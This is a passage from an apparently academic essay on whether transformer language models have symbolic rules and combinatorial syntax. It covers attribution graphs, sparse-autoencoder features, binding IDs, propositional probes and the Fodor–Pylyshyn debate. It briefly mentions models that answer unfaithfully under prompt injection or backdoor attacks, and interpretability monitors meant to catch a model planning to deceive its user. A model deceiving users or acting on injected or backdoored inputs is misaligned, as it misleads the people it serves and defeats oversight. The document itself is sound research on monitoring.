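Graphs predict immediate effects better than distant ones. The strength of influence between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. Making the same change in the original and local replacement models produced similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. Rules on discrete symbols avoid this drift because each step gives the next an exact symbol. But the drift may come from the transcoder, so it doesn't show that the transformer lacks such rules.

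### Whether a graph describes a rule

An edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" records how much one group of features contributed to another on a single prompt, whereas a rule also covers cases that have not come up. The threshold on each feature does supply a condition, which can work like the "and" in a rule. But a graph ordinarily includes only active features, so it omits conditions that depend on something being absent. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph leaves them out.

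Arithmetic comes closer to a rule, because its operations should apply to any numbers. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promoted sums ending in 5, features for the approximate size promoted numbers around 92, and together they produced 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would give 92.

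The feature for 6 and 9 has a general condition, since the tens digits don't matter to it. Yet it is an entry in a table of digit pairs, and the network needs such entries for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature adds a contribution u(x) from the first number to a contribution v(y) from the second and activates above a threshold. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

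If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must too. The feature will then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot represent "the sum is 5" in one step. Claude avoids this limit by using intermediate features for particular pairs. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as several heuristics working together rather than a coherent procedure.

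Holding attention weights fixed leaves out more of the computation. For the Aunt Sally text above, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku ran from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but it did not show that the model had matched one "Aunt" with the other, which is the most rule-like step. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

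Sawant and Krejčí connect circuits and sparse features to neurosymbolic systems, which translate neural representations into explicit logical rules that a computer can run. A program translated from an attribution graph would keep the graph's fixed attention and unexplained errors. Even if the program reproduced the model's answers, the transformer might reach them differently.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

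Ameisen and colleagues call the dot product of one feature's decoder direction and another's encoder direction a virtual weight. It does not depend on the prompt. For cross-layer transcoders, they first add up the directions the earlier feature writes to the layers in between. A complete set of virtual weights would be the best candidate for general laws relating features, at least for effects that do not pass through attention.

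Interference makes the raw weights hard to use. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to apparently unrelated features. To filter these out, the team multiplied each weight V_st by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

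V′_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here E is an average over a large body of text. If s and t never occur together, E[a_s a_t] is zero, and so is the adjusted weight, however large V_st is. The adjusted list for the game feature made much more sense. But many connections with tiny unadjusted weights moved to the top of the list, so the order depended heavily on the statistics of the text as well as on the network. The adjustment also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time as the other.

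A rule has to cover combinations of features that have never occurred, but correcting virtual weights for interference sets the weights for exactly those combinations to zero. The raw weights cover them but also include interference. Until researchers can remove the interference without relying on familiar text, virtual weights are better evidence of how a model usually behaves than of general rules it follows.

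In a narrow domain, the problem largely goes away. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining weights were interpretable. For instance, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both fed features that promote numbers ending in 5. These connections hold for many prompts, so they are a small example of a law that doesn't depend on the particular prompt.

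In other cases, feature splitting makes it hard to state a law over features, because a law needs a single item for its conclusion. In a test of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the transcoder grew.

### Operations over variables

The strongest evidence for rules comes from attention heads, which attribution graphs take as given. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on patterns of arbitrary tokens. After two examples of an ABA pattern, such as "cup tree cup" and "lamp fish lamp", the model had to complete "road blue" with "road". In an ABB pattern, the answer would be "blue". The model was right 95% of the time, and because the tokens were random, it could not rely on learned associations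 between words.

Yang and colleagues found three types of attention head, working in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example. They represent the last token as an A or a B, depending on which earlier token it repeats.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that currently fills the predicted role and copy it to the output.

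The last step resembles what a computer does when it fetches the value of a variable.

To check that the heads carry variables rather than words, the team compared pairs of prompts. In one pair, the prompts contain "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup", so "cup" comes last in both but is an A in the first and a B in the second. The prompts end with the incomplete examples "road blue" and "blue road", so the correct answer to both is "road". Copying information about the answer from one prompt to the other should therefore change nothing, while copying the variable should change the answer to "blue". Copying the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads pushed the model toward "blue". Removing the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all heads in the model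 were removed.

Here the same operation applies to arbitrary tokens according to their place in a pattern, which is most of what Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion requires. But the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the variables were not fully abstract, and Yang and colleagues think the model only approximates the three steps. Every token was also familiar from training, even if its place in the pattern was new. The experiment examined heads, so it doesn't show whether an SAE would find a feature for "A" or "B".

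A follow-up by Li and Webb (2026), *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, makes such a feature more plausible. They trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. At each layer, they averaged the activation vectors at the last token of the example over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then subtracted the ABA average from the ABB average. Adding this difference to the activations for a new ABA prompt made the model answer as if the rule were ABB. This worked on essentially every prompt in models trained on varied enough data. One fixed direction per layer can therefore switch the rule, regardless of which words fill the pattern.

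Correct answers alone did not guarantee this. Li and Webb trained some models with certain tokens restricted to role A and others to role B. As the restricted share rose from none to all of the vocabulary, the switch's success rate fell from 98% to almost zero, though accuracy on familiar assignments stayed near perfect. When they reversed the roles, fully restricted models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with much larger vocabularies succeeded. The small-vocabulary models had apparently learned which token belongs in which role, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's network with its separate connections.

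Adding variety by training on more rules also helped. With 100 unrestricted tokens, the switch worked 5% of the time in models trained on two rules and 95% of the time in models trained on ten. The architecture mattered much less, since networks without attention reached 100%. The small transformers reproduced only part of Llama's mechanism. They developed abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they applied the rule by gradually rotating the two tokens' vectors until the right one was in position for the output.

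### Transformers trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a transformer whose parts are simple enough to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits needed to reach the same accuracy on simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

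One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the presence signal to find the mark and copies its type to the current position. Neither signal depends on the string's contents, so the circuit is a good example of an operation that responds to form.

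In another task, the correct prediction depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position where the program creates a set. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that position and copies the type from there. In principle this works for any name the heads can match, much like looking up a value by its address.

A third circuit, which decides how to close a list, only approximates the rule of counting brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, as does one bracket in 10, so a long nested list can give the same average as a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, so they may also average instead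 of counting.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have one function everywhere, which small circuits for chosen tasks do not show. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. They then restored the weight only where the program applied. The program passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss and restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered at most 25%.

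On text not used to write the descriptions, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues had descriptions that passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. So even in sparse models, most connections lack a simple rule for when they matter, and a passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. Sparse training is also inefficient, and Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their circuits show that transformers can learn rules over readable units when training encourages it, but large language models are not trained that way.

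## Whether features have combinatorial syntax

Symbol manipulation needs a combinatorial syntax, which builds complex representations from simpler ones so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. For example, a rule that derives P from P&Q works on every expression of that form because P is part of the expression, and the rule could not apply to a representation without parts.

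In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that features very similar to those an SAE adds together are not parts in the sense that combinatorial syntax requires. They were criticizing "microfeatures", which are finer units of meaning than everyday concepts. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, proposed to spread each everyday concept over many microfeatures. A learning procedure derives both microfeatures and SAE features from the statistics of its input, and neither kind has to match an English word.

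### Features and constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network does not have complex symbols just because it represents concepts as lists of microfeatures. Suppose it represents CUP with a list that includes "has a handle". Calling "has a handle" a constituent of CUP would confuse meaning with syntax. If cups have handles by definition, then "has a handle" applies to everything that CUP applies to, but this is a relation between what the two predicates describe. A constituent is literally part of the larger expression, as "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary", so nobody can write that sentence without writing the name. CUP does not contain "has a handle" in this way, any more than the phrase "is a bachelor" contains the phrase "is an unmarried man".

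A language could have unanalysable words for both "cup" and "has a handle" without changing the relation between their meanings. A language whose basic vocabulary contained only microfeatures could still combine them into sentences. Whether a system breaks concepts down into features is therefore independent of whether its representations have constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that classical theorists had long used feature analyses in phonetics, vision and the study of word meaning, so the existence of sub-conceptual features does not favour either classical or connectionist architectures.

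This limits what successful decompositions of SAE features can show. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE rebuilt the "Einstein" direction partly from "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Even a perfect decomposition of this kind would only break a concept into its components, as when CUP is analysed partly as "has a handle". It would not show that the model can combine "Einstein" with other symbols to form a statement about Einstein.

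### Who loves whom

Some connectionists had suggested representing a whole sentence as a set of features that each join a word to a role, such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Subsets would take the place of constituents. The subset {loves, Mary-object} corresponds to the phrase "loves Mary", but {John-subject, Mary-object} and {John-subject, loves} don't correspond to any phrase. Nothing in the set distinguishes the subsets that are constituents from those that are not.

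Sentences with two clauses cause a worse problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider this set:

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

It fits the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. But "Mary-patient" does not specify whether Mary is loved or hated, and nothing links John to either verb. The set therefore fits three other beliefs equally well:

- John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.
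- John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally.
- John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary.

If n clauses each have their own agent, verb and patient, there are n! ways to match the verbs to the agents and n! ways to match the patients to the agents. This gives (n!)² readings, which is 4 for two clauses and 36 for three. Readings in which someone appears twice, such as John hating both Mary and Sally, add to the total.

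More specific features, such as one for John as the agent of loving Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but many more of them would be needed. Zhang and McCoy's sentences combine 77 occupations with five verbs. Representing words and roles separately takes 77 + 5 + 3 = 85 items. Having a feature for each word in each role takes 77 × 2 + 5 = 159 features, and having one for each complete clause takes 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645, one for every sentence in the data.

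Clause features also fail when the relation between clauses matters. "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" contain the same two clauses, so clause features alone cannot distinguish them. Covering every such pair in Zhang and McCoy's small vocabulary would take about 879 million features. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this growth a "grotesque explosion of primitives". They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

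The alternative is to give the features internal structure, so that the feature for John loving Mary contains representations of John, loving and Mary in their roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard this as conceding the argument, because those parts would be classical constituents.

### The features at one token

At a single token, an SAE produces a list much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's set, except that each feature also has a strength. Strengths could in principle sort the features into clauses, for example if "John-agent", "loves" and "Mary-patient" all had a strength of 5 and the other three had a strength of 2. But strength would be an unreliable way to mark clauses, because it already varies with how well a text fits a feature's label and affects how much the feature changes the output.

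SAEs can learn features for words in particular roles, such as the "actor as subject" feature that Zhang and McCoy found. Each of their sentences had only one clause, so these features were enough to identify the sentence. If a single vector summarised two clauses with the same kind of features, they would not show which words belonged to the same clause, so the vector would be compatible with four readings.

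Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, looked for such features in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. An SAE with 1,024 features, trained on the vectors at the last token of 2,000 such prompts, had at least one feature for each of the 16 names. That feature's average activity was 30 to 52 when the name was the indirect object and at most 7 when the name was the subject.

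The experiment does not show that these features represent a grammatical role, such as "Mary as indirect object". At the last token, the model is about to write the name, so a feature that means "the next word is Mary" would behave the same way.

They also account for little of the model's success. Removing one of the top ten features reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits, from about 3.7. With 15 features removed together, 98% of the answers were still correct. For names absent from the SAE's training data, the most active feature was outside the top ten. It was the same feature for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, so it could not by itself identify the name.

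An SAE can also miss a role that the model uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied the same task and compared SAEs with dictionaries built using labels. In the SAEs, concepts of slightly larger magnitude could hide a concept that mattered to the model's answer. The SAEs also split binary features into many smaller ones that were harder to interpret.

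### The features at many tokens

A transformer does not have to put a whole sentence into one vector, because attention heads can read the vectors at several token positions. Suppose that an SAE found these features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally":

| Position | Word | Role | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | John | agent | 1 |
| loves | loves | verb | 1 |
| Mary | Mary | patient | 1 |
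| Bill | Bill | agent | 2 |
| hates | hates | verb | 2 |
| Sally | Sally | patient | 2 |

"John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have exactly the same features overall, but "clause 1" occurs at the position of "Mary" in the first sentence and "Sally" in the second. Each word's role is represented at the same position as the word, and the clause feature links the words that belong together. A later attention head could identify whom John loves by attending to the patient with the same clause feature as "John".

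This arrangement avoids the explosion in the number of features. For Zhang and McCoy's vocabulary, two-clause sentences need 77 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 87 features, and two more for "cause" and "effect" would cover "because". The SAE's dictionary lists "Mary", "patient" and "clause 1" as separate entries, so it contains none of the syntax. The structure lies in which features share a position and which positions share a clause feature.

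Evidence of combinatorial syntax has to show that the model marks which words belong together and then uses those marks. A separate vector for each word is not in itself such evidence, since the prompt is already a string of separate words.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found marks of this kind. They gave language models short texts, for example one placing Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds one vector to both members of the first pair and another to both members of the second. In simplified notation, the vectors at the two countries are

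France + b_1 and Thailand + b_2

The vectors at "Alice" and "Bob" each contain a mark that matches the one on that person's country, though the two marks may differ in form. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose mark matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt call these marks binding IDs.

They estimated the difference b_2 − b_1 by averaging over 500 samples. Adding the difference to the vector for the first country and subtracting it from the vector for the second should swap the marks but leave the countries in place. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The results for LLaMA 30B, scored against the original text, were:

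| Change to the vectors | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' marks | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's marks | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Making both swaps restored the correct answers, as expected if the model compares marks. If the swaps simply damaged the vectors, two would do more damage than one.

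The marks stay with the vectors when their positions change. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two people or the two countries gradually swapped places, the answers barely changed. The marks also transfer fairly well between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right a third of the time, marks taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Marks from a task about fruits gave 80%, marks from one about coloured shapes gave 71%, and marks from one with longer attributes gave only 47%.

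Every sufficiently large model tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. This meets an important part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, which requires the physical counterpart of a structure to cause the system's behaviour. But vectors between two binding IDs, or beyond them, often worked as binding IDs too, and the model confused binding IDs that were too close together, so they are not a list of discrete labels.

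### Three ways to retrieve the same answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines longer lists. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves, a model could look up the fourth pair, look up the pair containing Tim, or follow a pointer that leads directly to "tea". All three give the right answer, so the model's behaviour does not show which one it uses.

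To separate these possibilities, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at its last token into the first prompt, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. If the vector encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "the pair with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

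All nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, a group's position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated with the other two mechanisms. A simple causal model that combined all three had 95% agreement with the language models' next-token probabilities.

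The language models' retrieval is structured, because the same mechanisms work for many different words, but it becomes less precise as the list gets longer. A computer that stores 20 pairs in memory, by contrast, does not confuse the tenth with the eleventh. The mechanisms also treat structure differently. Looking up the pair that contains Tim uses a relation between two words, while a direct pointer to "tea" can produce the answer after the model has used that relation at an earlier step.

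### Propositional probes

If marks link the right words, researchers should be able to read whole propositions from the activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tried this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." A list of active concepts would include Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but it would not show who has which job. Their method is meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

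In an example Chalmers describes, one probe finds names, such as Greg, and another finds countries, such as Italy. A binding probe then checks whether the vectors for a name and a country have matching values in the subspace that contains the binding marks. If they do, the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The researchers need one probe for each kind of word and one for binding, instead of a separate probe for every possible proposition.

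The probes, trained on simple templates, also worked on texts rewritten as short stories and on Spanish translations. Feng and colleagues also tested prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias, three situations in which models answer unfaithfully. The decoded propositions remained faithful to the text, so the activations can contain correct bindings that the model's answer does not reflect.

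The method only works in a closed world, where researchers specify the possible properties and values in advance. SAEs, by contrast, find concepts that nobody has specified. Chalmers rules out an SAE having a separate feature for every proposition, and suggests combining SAEs with binding probes. The SAE would then supply the vocabulary and the probe the syntax.

### Testing for a bag of concepts

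Wes Gurnee and colleagues used one direction per vocabulary token to define a part of the activation vector that they call a verbalizable workspace. It accounts for little of the variance but strongly affects the model's output, and researchers have proposed reading it to monitor what a model is thinking. Dawlah and colleagues asked whether this workspace contains bindings as well as concepts.

A monitor of this kind would need bindings, because a model planning to deceive its user and a user planning to deceive the model involve the same concepts in different roles. Dawlah and colleagues tested the distinction with 2,400 simpler sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared as the agent and as the patient (the one acted on), both earlier and later in the sentence, so that word order would not reveal the role. For example, the doctor is the agent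 in both "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse was treated by the doctor".

They then trained linear probes to predict the role from the vector at the end of the sentence. Random guessing would be right half the time. For each sentence, they approximated the workspace part of the vector with up to 16 of the vocabulary directions.

| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) |
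|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Probes recovered slightly less information about roles from the workspace than from a random subspace of the same size. This was also true of more flexible probes, including one that could multiply entries of the vector together, which is necessary for reading some tensor product representations. In these tests, the workspace seems to represent concepts without their roles.

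The other experiments were less conclusive. Pushing the vectors along a direction for "agent" changed whom two of the models named as the agent, but did so regardless of the person's role in the sentence. Pushing along the direction for someone who was not in the sentence had a similar effect on the measure of binding. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the workspace, a check on the method, should have clearly changed the answer. It shifted the relevant probability by less than half a percentage point, so the edits may have been too weak to reveal an effect on binding.

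Removing the ten most active workspace directions at a person's token specifically damaged binding in one of the three models, Gemma 3 27B. Its accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, while it still answered 92% of questions about the people's professions correctly. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. The workspace can therefore matter for binding even when a probe cannot read the roles from it. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding, although one of the tests on Gemma 3 12B was uninformative because accuracy on the comparison task also fell.

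Like an SAE's output, the workspace is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, all with positive strengths. But its dictionary has one entry per vocabulary token, so it has no obvious entry for "the doctor is the agent". An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole vector, including the part from which probes could read the roles. The experiment shows that a list of word-like concepts can leave out roles that the model represents, but an SAE might still include them.

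### What an SAE could find of binding

An SAE could have a single feature for "doctor as agent", or separate features for "doctor" and "agent" that are both active at the word "doctor". Only the second option gives the role its own feature, so that a rule could apply to the role regardless of the word. But once the dictionary is large enough, the sparsity penalty favours the single feature, for the same reason that it favours "blue square" over "blue" plus "square".

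The evidence for a general "agent" direction in the vectors is also mixed. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs of people and tested them on the third pair. At the person's own token, the probes were right 59% to 64% of the time, but probes on a random 16-dimensional subspace did about as well. At the end of the sentence, accuracy on the new pair fell to 28%, far below chance. The researchers attribute the below-chance result to the design of the test. The near-perfect scores on the training pairs could therefore come from directions specific to those pairs.

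Zhang and McCoy's experiments with sentences give better evidence of shared parts. They built probes for subjects and for objects from a single set of word vectors. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained separately for each role. In another test, three language models read "the actor will see the student" and had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Using the fitted word and role vectors to replace "actor" with "linguist" had almost the same effect as copying the activations from a real sentence about a linguist. However, a dictionary with separate entries for "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" could produce the same replacement, so the probe result is stronger evidence of shared parts.

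Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a way to look for such shared parts in an SAE's dictionary. Suppose a model stores an ordered pair of items x and y as

z = x + A y

where the matrix A marks the second place in the pair. If v_i is the direction for a concept in the first place, then A v_i is its direction in the second, and an SAE will list both as if they were unrelated. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. If a single matrix mapped a large number of features onto their echoes, the dictionary would have a systematic structure that its list of entries does not show. Their argument is conceptual, and they present it as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

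Echoes could also explain why a feature that detects a concept well may be a poor way to control it. Suppose one direction represents toxicity in the current word and its echo represents toxicity in the previous word. A probe could detect toxic text using either, but removing only one might have little effect on what the model writes next.

Binding marks may be harder for an SAE to find. If they were arbitrary and differed from text to text, an SAE would have no recurring direction to learn, as Wattenberg and Viégas warn. Feng and Steinhardt's results make this less likely, at least for short lists, because the marks survived averaging over hundreds of texts, and marks from one task worked in another. An SAE could therefore plausibly learn a feature for "second pair in the list". But the marks vary continuously, so an SAE might represent them with several features that cover overlapping ranges,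 as it would a circle of times of the week. A label such as "second item" would also leave out the feature's function of linking one word to another.

### Structure outside the dictionary

A defender of a symbolic level can accept that an SAE's dictionary has no syntax and look for syntax in the relations among token positions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives this approach some support. It probed Llama 3.1 70B on texts about objects in seven boxes whose contents change, and found that the model does not consistently hold the state of all the boxes in the residual stream of the last token. The model may instead keep the information at many positions and retrieve the relevant part when asked a question.

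Some relations may not correspond to directions in individual activation vectors at all. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a finding by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning about BERT, an earlier transformer. For two words in a sentence with vectors t_i and t_j, there is a matrix M such that

‖M t_i − M t_j‖² ≈ the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree

A parse tree records which words depend on which others, so the distances between words in the tree contain information about grammatical structure. An SAE that describes one position at a time has no feature for such a distance, because it involves two positions. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training SAEs on the differences between vectors instead, which might yield features for relations.

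Both replies leave open how much of classical syntax the models have. Fodor and Pylyshyn require constituents that can contain other constituents, as in "Bill knows that John loves Mary". The experiments with binding marks mostly used flat lists of pairs, where a single set of marks is enough. BERT's distances do reflect nested phrases, but this is a correlation that researchers found by fitting a matrix. An intervention like Feng and Steinhardt's swap, applied to a clause inside another clause, would test whether a model also uses nested structure.

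## Features and the Fodor–Pylyshyn dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network with nested structure, and rules that use it, is a symbolic machine, and that its units and connections are only the hardware it runs on. If experiments eventually found such structure and rules in transformers, then by this argument the finding would not show that neural networks can rival symbolic machines. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a network without such structure cannot explain human thought. Together, the two claims form a dilemma for anyone who offers neural networks as an alternative to symbolic theories of the mind.

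### Systematicity

The dilemma starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and explain it by a classical architecture, or "language of thought", in which representations have combinatorial syntax and processes respond to that syntax.

If a mind has the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" and builds thoughts on the pattern noun–verb–noun, it can form four thoughts, including that John loves John. None of the four can be missing, because the same parts and pattern produce them all. A network with a separate unit for each thought could have any subset of the four, so finding one thought in it would give no reason to expect the others.

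The argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. An adequate theory of cognitive architecture has to explain why.
3. A network without structured representations, and processes that respond to their structure, cannot explain it.
4. A network that has both implements a classical architecture.
5. A network theory is therefore either inadequate or no alternative to the classical theory.

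McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, still put the challenge to connectionists in this form.

The charge of implementation depends on distinguishing between levels. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a level is cognitive if its states represent things in the world. They allowed that the brain might be a neural network at some lower level, as a computer is a set of circuits beneath its programs. If SAE features refer to what their labels describe, then describing a model by its features is a cognitive description, and the dispute is about how those features are organised.

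### How the dilemma applies to features

A complete case for a symbolic level in transformers has six premises:

- The dictionary reflects the network and not just a choice of coordinates.
- Its features mean what concepts mean.
- Together they leave out nothing that affects the model's behaviour.
- The inventory of features is fixed.
- The transformer operates on features by rules.
- Features combine into structured wholes.

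If all the premises held except those about rules and structure, features would be a vocabulary without a grammar. A list containing "John", "Mary" and "loving" fits both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it cannot explain why a model that can represent one can represent the other. The charge of inadequacy would then apply to the feature account, but the transformer itself might still be systematic because of structure outside the dictionary.

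If all six premises held, a transformer would be a classical machine at the level of its features. The conclusion that it merely implements a classical architecture would disappoint anyone who hoped for an alternative to the classical theory, but anyone who believes that a symbolic level was there all along would welcome it.

The hardest case is a transformer that has rules and structure but whose features do not fully describe it. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini (1996) holds that a lower-level account implements a higher-level one only if the higher-level account is a complete, precise and algorithmic description of how the system changes. A BASIC program describes the computer running it in this way. By this definition, a transformer would not merely implement a symbolic system if reconstruction error affected later layers and no account in terms of features could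 predict that error.

### Tensor products and the tokening requirement

Smolensky's own answer to the dilemma was the tensor product representation, which *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* sets out in full. Because it distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", it seems to provide structure without a classical symbolic architecture.

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered with a stricter definition of a constituent, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought* (1997). One expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is "tokened" whenever the other is. To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it, a sense unrelated to a language model's tokens. Written sentences meet this condition, but the tensor product in the earlier example does not. John's vector was (2, 1), and no row or column of the sentence's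 table, (2.6, 0.8; 2.8, 2.4), is (2, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts of a tensor product are not really there and so cannot cause anything, and that the vector at most represents a structure it does not have.

They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition, since it can be written as the sum of countless pairs of other vectors. Guarini replies that a classical machine also has to be built to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than inside the words. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries provide another answer, because under their conditions only one dictionary fits the data. However, real activations probably do not meet those conditions, and even if they did, the network need not use the decomposition that this dictionary gives.

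Another of their objections bears more directly on transformers. One can wire a network so that it can represent aRb only if it can also represent bRa, but one could just as easily wire it so that it can represent aRb only if it can also represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini accepts this for networks in general but not for tensor product networks, which can bind any filler to any role. A transformer's architecture does not guarantee this ability. Li and Webb's small transformers learned either a general rule or which token belongs in which role, depending on their training data. Systematicity in transformers therefore comes at least partly from training. A classical architecture does not strictly guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" can only be a subject.

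### What counts as classical

The philosopher Tim van Gelder accepted that classical representations contain their parts as a written sentence contains its words. He called this concatenative compositionality. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building a whole from its parts and recovering them. Tensor products meet this requirement because binding builds the whole and unbinding recovers the parts. Van Gelder concluded that networks could have compositional representations and still be a real alternative to a language of thought.

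Aydede disagrees, arguing that Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical architecture by combinatorial syntax and processes that respond to it, and that neither condition requires concatenation. How a system physically realises its syntax is an implementation detail. If a tensor product network meets both conditions, it has a language of thought, though perhaps a new and exciting kind. Aydede leaves open whether any network meets them, but points out that Fodor and McLaughlin never showed that processes can respond only to explicitly present parts.

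Guarini draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that the network does not implement the classical machine because the operations that decompose a tensor product do not correspond step by step to those that decompose a sentence. The disagreement is mostly about how much of a classical machine a network must copy to count as one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) could cite no major classicist who had conceded in print that a network explained systematicity non-classically. This is unsurprising on Aydede's definition, under which any network that explained systematicity with syntax would count as classical.

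### Whether the argument proves too much

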